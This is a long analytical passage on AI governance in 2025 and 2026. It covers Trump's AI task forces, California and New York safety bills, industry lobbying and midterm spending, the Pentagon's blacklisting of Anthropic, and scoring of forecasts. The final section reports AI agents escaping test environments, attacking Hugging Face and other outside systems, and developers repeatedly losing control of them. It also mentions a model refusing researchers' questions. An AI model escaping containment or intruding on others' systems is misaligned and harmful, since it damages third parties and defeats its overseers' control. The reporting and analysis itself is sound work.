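On October 4, 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). It coordinates federal AI policy, as a White House council did under Biden's order. Its members are to consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others, work out how existing liability law applies to AI companies, and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. They first met in the last week of October. Andrew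 Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair, according to Baker Botts. In November the Justice Department created a separate task force to work with Clayton on foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who exploit AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The latest development was a meeting on December 3 between administration officials and the six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they set:

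| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for monitoring models |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The order of these dates is odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the standards that the audit will presumably use, and the directors may review compliance on the day the standards take effect. Still, the 2023 commitments never had a timetable. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, and the December meeting answered only part of that question. No company has yet met or missed a deadline, so there is no evidence on whether the Accord works.

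### Inconstancy or learning

Within 17 months, the same president canceled a requirement to report on powerful models and then asked to see such models before release. A supporter of the government-failure theory can see this as a sign that the government had no settled policy. A defender of the reversal would say that officials responded to new facts, as they should.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether each change followed new information about the risk. The revocation in January 2025 resulted from an election. No discovery about AI that month had made test reports less useful, and Trump had promised the revocation more than a year earlier. The order of June 2026 did follow new information, since Crowell & Moring's lawyers linked it to AI models' growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also came before the Hugging Face break-in, so it was not simply a reaction to a public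 accident.

The September Accord is harder to classify. The summer's incidents had shown that companies could lose control of their own agents, and Trump responded by giving the companies the main role in checking themselves. Crowell & Moring thought that he had "apparently" moved in the opposite direction from June. But the June step and the Accord are both voluntary, and neither allows the government to stop a release. On this reading, Trump consistently refused to compel companies after January 2025, and only his level of interest changed. The government-failure view would explain the refusal if it came from a wish to please the industry, but a sincere belief that compulsion would slow American companies down would also explain it. Public documents cannot show which of the two mattered more.

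The state of the testing center is the strongest evidence that the government has been inconsistent. If it had learned that it needed to examine models, it would presumably have built up the staff who examine them. The center had one director for a few days in April and another for a few months, its budget did not increase, and three of its senior staff were moving to another office. Clayton's report may recommend more, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. As of early December, however, requests for access had grown much faster than the capacity to use it.

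The interruption also did harm, though the harm is easy to overstate. For more than 16 months the government had no standing right to learn what the largest developers were training or what their tests had found. Reports under Biden's order might have alerted officials earlier to the cyber skills that worried them in 2026, but they would not have given officials the power to stop a release, and the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic already provided a good deal of information. The lasting damage may be to companies' expectations. As Kydland and Prescott's argument implies, a company that expects each president to cancel the last one's rules has little reason to spend money preparing for them. The June order and the Accord have the same weakness as Biden's order, because a president of the other party could abandon both in January 2029.

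### Verdict on predictions 5 and 6

Prediction 5, that measures without a statute end when the government changes, was right about Biden's order and wrong about the two institutes. Scoring all three cases avoids counting only the famous one. Suppose a believer in the government-failure view had given an 80 percent chance that a Republican president would revoke the order, and a 50 percent chance that each new government would close its institute. A forecaster with no theory might have said 40 percent for the order, 30 percent for the American institute (already knowing about the revocation) and 20 percent for the British one.

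| Event | Believer | No theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes the order | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |
| The American institute survives | 50% | 70% | 0.7 |
| The British institute survives | 50% | 80% | 0.6 |

The prediction was right about the order and wrong about the institutes. The ratios multiply to about 0.9, so a reader who began at even odds would barely move, ending at 47 percent. The average Brier scores are 0.18 for the believer and 0.16 for the forecaster with no theory. A narrower prediction, that a new government removes the duties its predecessor placed on powerful companies, would have done better, but it was worded after the event, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

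Governments renamed both institutes, one of them twice, so the renaming half of Prediction 6 came true. This is weak evidence, because governments often rename things. Britain's trade and industry department had three successors in turn from 2007, and the last was split into several new departments in 2023. If a forecaster with no theory had given a 60 percent chance that the American institute would have a new name by the end of 2026, and someone who believed the theory had given 85 percent, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.4.

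The prediction of redirection fails for the British institute, which kept nearly all of its work, and holds partly for the American one. Trump's officials added the study of foreign rivals and brought the center closer to the White House, as the prediction implies, but they kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers that Biden's officials had begun. How much testing the center still does, and whether anyone acts on the results, will remain unclear unless it publishes them.

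## How companies and governments pressed each other over AI rules

Trump's revocation of the Biden order removed the only federal duty on the largest AI developers, so the argument over binding rules moved to state capitals, Congress and Brussels. AI companies lobbied in all of these places, and by 2026 their executives and investors were also spending heavily on elections. Prediction 7 is that the resulting rules favor well-organized firms. Governments also pressed companies, most openly when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026. Prediction 8 is that officials favor short-term national or military advantage, and that dispute tests the military part.

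### What counts as capture

People on every side of the AI debate have accused their opponents of regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture more strictly, as policy that goes against the public interest and that companies brought about through some identifiable channel. A good law isn't capture just because companies wanted it. The definition covers rules that are too weak or missing, as well as Stigler's case of established firms that want strict rules to keep newcomers out.

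Researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which of 15 channels of influence mattered most. Agenda-setting, such as telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, came up in 15 interviews, and direct lobbying in 13. Influence over academics came up in ten and the withholding of information in nine. Only four interviewees named donations and gifts as an important channel, a number that would probably be different today.

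Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that protect the leading firms, a concern raised in only three interviews. One economist said that barriers to entry were irrelevant for "billion-dollar training runs," because the cost of training already keeps newcomers out.

The interviewees gave these informed impressions before any American bill on the most advanced models had reached a governor's desk. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, so there is no agreed standard of the public interest. A bill's defeat will look like good government to someone who thinks the bill would have crippled startups, and like capture to someone who thinks it would have prevented a disaster. It is easier to check whether lobbying tilted a rule in some firms' favor, by comparing the rule before and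 after companies lobbied on it and asking which firms bear its cost.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe how groups with different motives can support the same law. In the American South, Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported the same laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists' moral case gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

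A company's gain from a rule therefore doesn't show that the rule is bad, since Sunday closing laws might have reduced drinking no matter who profited. A better test is whether the rule has features that help the company without serving the rule's stated purpose. Requiring a license for every AI model, even small ones, would protect large companies from smaller competitors while adding little to public safety. A rule that covers only models above a high size threshold doesn't give large companies that protection.

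### The licensing forecast of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, and added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen answered in June with an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Using Yandle's terms, he described the heads of AI companies as bootleggers who would profit if government rules protected them from startups and open-source competitors. Like Peltzman, he used the banking reforms of 2010 as an example. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation that autumn against the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

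Both men had interests of their own, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and Meta was giving its models away. Wei and colleagues cite both of them, and Altman, when they question how sincere such talk is. But the forecast was clear enough to test, and it was a fair application of Stigler's theory.

Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system for AI in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. The large companies did not push hard for it either. While OpenAI's Sam Altman was calling for regulation in public, the company was asking European officials to soften parts of the EU's AI Act. Wei and colleagues found that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

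The laws that passed also ran against Andreessen's forecast, because they exempted small companies. If a law's audits and reports cost a developer $10 million a year, that would be about 0.015 percent of revenue for a company with $68 billion in annual revenue, which was Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and 20 percent for a startup with $50 million. A law that applied to both would have the effect Andreessen feared. But the main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same $10 million would be less than 2 percent.

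### California's two bills

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors each year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers for violations. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several members of Congress from California. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain of this.

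Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based only on their size and cost, though a small model might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Most of the industry had wanted a veto, but that alone doesn't show why he issued one.

Newsom then convened a working group of academics and industry experts, which reported in June 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations and was "much narrower than its predecessor." SB 53 relies on disclosure. Developers must publish a safety framework, report on each major new model, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and notify it of serious incidents. Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote.

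Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, writing that it would have preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state rules, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) treats the preference for federal law as a departure from the company's earlier position.

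OpenAI (2025) warned that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures and asked readers to imagine the Space Race under state-by-state rules on transistors. In a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked the state to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with its own law. American testing agreements were voluntary, so if California had counted them, a company could have met a legal duty by keeping a voluntary promise.

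Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had worked on SB 53, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had tried to weaken the bill. He also accused OpenAI of intimidating Encode, a three-person organization that had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his suit against the company. Newsom signed the bill at the end of September without the substitution OpenAI had asked for.

### Overriding the states

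Companies that disliked state laws could also seek the more ambitious remedy of preemption, in which federal law or action overrides state rules on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Many technology companies and investors favored the idea, but Dario Amodei and state officials from both parties publicly opposed it. The Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money to keep it within the rules for budget bills, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

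That vote was the industry's clearest defeat in these years, and it fits Olson's reasoning about which favors organized groups can win. A ban on every state AI law would have affected child safety, election deepfakes and musicians' voices, so it drew opposition from many groups that would have ignored a narrow exemption for a few AI developers.

Supporters tried again that December but failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump then signed his order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws and other officials to consider withholding some broadband money from states whose AI rules they considered burdensome. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework in March 2026, and that states kept passing AI laws regardless. An executive order can't cancel a state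 law by itself, so the states' rules stood unless a court or Congress removed them.

By the November 2026 elections, Congress had still not overridden state AI laws, and its newest proposals would add federal powers. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, a Reuters report, describes two. The "AI Kill Switch Act," which House members proposed in July, would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered lives or the economy. In September, a bipartisan group of senators was debating a power to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to contest those decisions in federal court. Lawmakers left to campaign soon afterward and had not advanced the Senate proposal by late October.

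New York's legislature passed a law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original text would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the top fine to $3 million. The final law is still stricter than SB 53 in places, since developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours and a state office will oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027.

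| Measure | Who pushed for it | Who resisted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Wiener, safety groups, Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after changes | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm | Newsom vetoed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules, 2025 | House Republicans, many technology companies and investors | State officials of both parties, Anthropic | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
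| SB 53, 2025 | Wiener, Encode, Anthropic | OpenAI sought a way around it | Newsom signed it, without audits |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Its author, Alex Bores, and safety groups | Technology investors and trade groups | Hochul signed a weaker version |
| Preemption by executive order, December 2025 | Trump, technology investors | State officials | In force, but Congress has not followed |

### Europe's delay

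Organized firms did better in Brussels. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, and most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and the EU has since postponed the start to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

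The Commission had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. If so, companies helped create the reason for the delay, but no other interviewee raised this suspicion.

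The delay did little for the developers of the most advanced models, whose duties under the same Act had begun in August 2025. They had lobbied earlier, while legislators were drafting the Act. Wei and colleagues' European interviewees described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold that defines an advanced model. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have spared the company. In 2023, 77 percent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with the industry.

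### Lobbyists and campaign money

The companies spent little on federal lobbying at first. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Even so, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and the industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite.

Election spending was much larger. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and investors including Andreessen's firm launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light federal rules in place of state ones. A rival network, Public First, formed within months to support stricter rules. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*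 (Sledge, 2026). The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Race of Alex Bores, New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

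Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

The best test of the money's influence was the June Democratic primary for Congress, which Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, lost. Leading the Future had opposed him, and his defeat served as a warning to other legislators who might regulate AI. But its opponents had spent nearly twice as much supporting him, so money can't be the whole explanation.

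The victory had other drawbacks. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Two others who had written state AI laws, Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules. Leading the Future and an allied committee also spent $4.8 million backing a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

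By then the public had turned against the industry. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe the Democrats' victory as a warning to politicians who side with AI companies. Bores called an alliance with the worst of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign."

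Olson would not have expected the money to be this evenly matched, but an AI company and its chief executive were among those paying for the other side. Elections still don't remove the industry's advantage in the Senate, where a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the vote. A group that only wants to stop federal regulation therefore needs far fewer allies than one that wants to pass it.

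### The turn toward mandatory rules

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for binding law. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June, written mainly for the federal government. OpenAI did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In a letter of August 28, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI backed a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. On September 9 it endorsed that bill and three others, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

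Newsom signed dozens of AI bills that month, many to protect children and workers, but rejected a tougher law on AI safety. On September 18 he instead ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful systems by November 16. Anthropic and OpenAI both sent him proposals, which the Russian article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* ("Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed different ways to stop dangerous AI") compares.

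| Question | Anthropic, October 15 | OpenAI, October 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | A court, at the attorney general's request | The developer, under a legal duty to build shutdown mechanisms and use them |
| What can they stop? | Public release, use inside the company, further development | Training, a single agent, its access to tools or networks, or a whole service |
| Who checks the company? | Independent evaluators with access to its strongest models and internal information | Yearly auditors of its compliance, and separate technical reviewers when serious risks arise |
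| What must it publish? | A risk report at least every six months, which also covers much stronger internal models | The rules that the auditors check it against |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), Anthropic also wanted companies to pay evaluators through a state-run fund. Officials would grade evaluators on their reasoning and their record of finding risks, and could assign one to a company by lottery or rotation. This would remove the weakness in the White House Accord, under which companies hire their own auditors.

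Anthropic's letter drew contradictory headlines about kill switches. The company says every leading developer should be able to stop its models quickly, but it opposes a law focused on shutting down whole models. It would rather disable the misbehaving agent or cut off the customer involved, and thinks withdrawing a whole model makes sense only in extreme cases. OpenAI likewise says no universal off switch exists, and that a developer can't always disable copies of an openly released model running on other people's machines.

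On November 18 Newsom released his expert panel's recommendations, which go further than either company had gone. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that state officials could order an emergency shutdown themselves if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and that independent auditors would have to test models. Newsom is widely expected to run for president and presented the plan as a contrast with Trump. The recommendations are not yet law.

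Two of the panel's main ideas, outside audits and a way to shut models down, were already in SB 1047. OpenAI opposed that bill in 2024 but now supports a version of each idea. The company may simply have learned from an accident that happened in between.

A less generous reading is that the rules would protect established companies from competitors. Kimura, interviewed in Fortune (2026), said that staff, monitoring and review committees would burden young companies most and so create a regulatory "moat" around established ones. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom a year earlier against imposing duties meant for large companies on small ones. Nair, in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, also saw a moat, built from state laws that would become the model for a federal law. But Nair reports that OpenAI wanted the national rules to exempt startups and openly released models, the competitors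 a moat would have to keep out.

A congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study made a better case for self-interest. Large companies, the staffer said, may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. This fits Anthropic well. It already publishes risk reports every three to six months and gives METR employee-level access, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost its rivals. According to Politico, its draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or badly injuring 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. That threshold is close to SB 53's definition of catastrophe, and few models would meet it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for welcoming regulation may have helped it with a hostile electorate.

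OpenAI's proposal leaves the decision to stop a model with OpenAI. The company's request for yearly compliance audits is harder to explain as self-interest, since none of the evaluators it signed up in November checks whether it keeps its commitments. OpenAI may be willing to accept such audits only if its rivals must too, as Askell and colleagues would have predicted in 2019.

Both readings could be true, because a common rule benefits both the public and a company that fears careless rivals. The evidence for sincerity is somewhat stronger for Anthropic, which took similar positions before the accidents, though its support for SB 1047 was lukewarm. OpenAI changed its position more, and its president was funding the opposing side in the same election year. For either company, a letter to a governor takes little effort. On November 30 the leaders of both companies called again for tighter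 rules, according to Grande (2026). Better evidence will come when legislators write the details and the companies' lobbyists comment on them in private.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military came to use its model, Claude, in classified systems. In talks over new terms that winter, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted that it not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, to drop those limits. Almost immediately, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It agreed to all lawful uses but said that its contract and technical safeguards still ruled out uses like those Anthropic had refused.

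On March 3 Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that officials normally use for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon could instead have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The label barred Claude from Pentagon contracts and from other contractors' work for the Pentagon. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in separate courts.

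| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | Federal trial court in San Francisco, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish the company for its public statements | Because the company refused a contract term |
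| Outcome | Anthropic won, and an injunction blocks the label | The Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic, in violation of the First Amendment (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The appeals court in Washington considered largely the same facts, but the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favor because national security was at stake. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that one possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if a model stopped cooperating in the middle of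 an operation.

The majority ruled that the government could exclude Anthropic without showing that the company meant any harm. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was running. It was enough for the majority that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also agreed the Pentagon had skipped legally required steps before the exclusion, but called this harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this statute, like the other one, required a hostile motive.

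Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the exclusion stands, and contractors have to remove Claude from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has tested that figure.

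The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments and their officers are supposed to decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier that can rule out an operation takes part of that decision. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued more bluntly on television the day after Anthropic's stock market debut that the supply chain consists of weapons makers, so a product they can't use for weapons is a risk to it.

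This would justify choosing another supplier, but it is a weaker justification for a label that applies to a company even in other firms' contracts. The Pentagon's conduct also weakens its case. According to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that only immediate exclusion would do, even if an army may keep using a tool while it looks for a replacement.

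Hegseth also gave up the best available model, which the military valued. A department that cared only about short-term military advantage might have kept it and accepted two limits that, by Anthropic's account, left nearly every use open. Wolf's idea that agencies pursue internal goals may explain the decision better. The Pentagon wanted to establish that suppliers do not set conditions, and it gave up some capability to do so.

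The dispute combined market and government pressure in a way that neither side usually describes. Anthropic held a costly limit that a close rival did not hold in the same form, and under the market-failure view, competition should wear such limits down. The government added to the pressure by punishing the company that kept the limit and signing a contract with its competitor. Anthropic has kept both limits through early December 2026, which counts somewhat against prediction 1, but nine months is far short of the years required to test it.

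### Verdict on prediction 7 and the military part of prediction 8

Prediction 7, that rules tilt toward well-organized firms, was half right. Newsom vetoed the strict bill, SB 53 lost its audit requirement, the RAISE Act lost its ban on dangerous releases, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties after companies asked it to. But the largest AI companies did not get licenses that shut out their rivals, and Congress did not free them from state laws. The American laws that passed placed heavier burdens on large developers than on small ones. A rule passed over the big companies' united opposition would have refuted the prediction, but the companies were never united because Anthropic broke with the others each time.

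| Event | Believer in the government-failure view | No theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state laws on the largest developers come out weaker than first proposed | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| No licensing law that shuts out rivals by the end of 2026 | 70% | 90% | 0.78 |
| Congress does not override state AI laws before the 2026 elections | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |

With these illustrative figures, the ratios multiply to about 0.67, which would lower a reader's probability from 50 to 40 percent. The average Brier scores are 0.12 for the believer and 0.05 for the forecaster with no theory. Legislators usually weaken ambitious bills, so the part the theory got right was also the easiest to foresee. A believer who followed Olson more closely than Stigler would have done better by expecting companies to win on details and lose when the whole country was paying attention.

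The military part of prediction 8 came true, but almost any theory implies that a defense department will put military uses first. The blacklisting of an American company was the surprising part. If a believer in the theory had given it a 20 percent chance and a forecaster with no theory 10 percent, both would have had poor Brier scores, 0.64 and 0.81. But because the believer's probability was twice as high, the blacklisting would raise a reader's confidence in the theory from 50 to 67 percent. One dispute under one secretary can't support a much larger increase, particularly while the full appeals court may still hear the case.

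## The 2026 agent incidents and the slowdowns that followed

Until the summer of 2026, companies and governments argued mainly about harm that advanced AI might do in the future. Then several companies disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, had entered other organizations' systems during tests. These incidents and the companies' reactions test prediction 4, that companies put third parties at risk and that a company that slows down alone does not keep to the slower pace. The public response tests the rest of prediction 8, that officials act on distant risks only after a visible incident.

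### Whose systems the agents entered

The main case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that should have had no connection to the outside. Agents running on the models escaped to the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the number of agents at about 700. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

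KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at three other leading companies alongside OpenAI's.

| Company | Outsiders affected | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI announced its part on July 21 |
| Anthropic | Three organizations that it did not name | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on July 30 |
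| Meta | One company | Meta blamed a misconfiguration during tests by an outside security firm (August 5) |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed it on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked |

According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also got into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. OpenAI admitted that its models had reached Australian government websites, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized for how the company had handled the matter, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* ("OpenAI has cut off models' direct internet access during training"). By the autumn, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet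 access*.

OpenAI also told California officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. As IBTimes UK points out, this is the company's own count of lost control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Some of these incidents may have harmed nobody, while a single escape could have affected several organizations.

The market-failure view was right that third parties would bear harm. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face and the Australian government, neither of which had agreed to take part. OpenAI's agents also broke into its own research systems, but OpenAI had chosen to run the test.

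It is harder to show that OpenAI took too little care because others would bear the consequences. In the opening example of this subject, a firm skips a second round of testing because most of the benefit would go to strangers. OpenAI's monitoring fits that pattern, because before July the company could have paid for something like the continuous monitoring it runs now. But its engineers may have believed that the test environment would contain the agents. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents were escaping. Ignoring the signs would suggest bad incentives, while missing them would suggest incompetence or bad luck. The state has not yet had to prove either.

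The fact that incidents occurred at four companies doesn't show whether competition caused them. Competitive pressure might have led all four to take the same shortcut, or they might all have underestimated the same difficult technical problem. Public laboratories with no competitors have let dangerous germs escape, so accidents during testing aren't unique to markets.

### What the companies stopped, and for how long

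The companies' next steps fit the market-failure view less well. OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or delayed valuable work, though no law required them to.

| Slowdown | Length | Stated reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down a service that its training runs used, July 20 | Some work soon resumed | Agents had compromised its research systems | Delays to research |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release, August | Two weeks | To secure its test environments and widen monitoring | Its largest planned run waited until August 28 |
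| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments, August | Several weeks | To improve alignment and security | Weeks of that training |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning and internal use of its strongest models, September | Until October 1 | A model had reached the internet | Up to 11 days of that work |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Open-ended | Unauthorized behavior by the model | The planned October release |
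| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model, November 30 | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety and security | A later model |
| Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research | 14 days per model | To try out a limit it wants in law | Two weeks without its best model's help |

OpenAI's pauses were partial. OpenAI said that in July it stopped runs that could execute code or reach the internet, restored those abilities in limited form fairly quickly, and then went through the remaining workloads one at a time. It announced the August pause on the 18th, two weeks after it began, and said that other research had continued. It said the pause fulfilled its commitment to slow or stop work that it could not make safe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports a second reason, early evidence that Astra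 might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. UA.News dates the escape to September 2 and The Geek to September 20, which fits better with OpenAI's announcement of the pause late that month. When OpenAI restarted on October 1, it gave models in training a stored copy of the web instead of the real one. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had therefore resumed before outsiders finished looking for weaknesses, though it had started its own campaign to find them.

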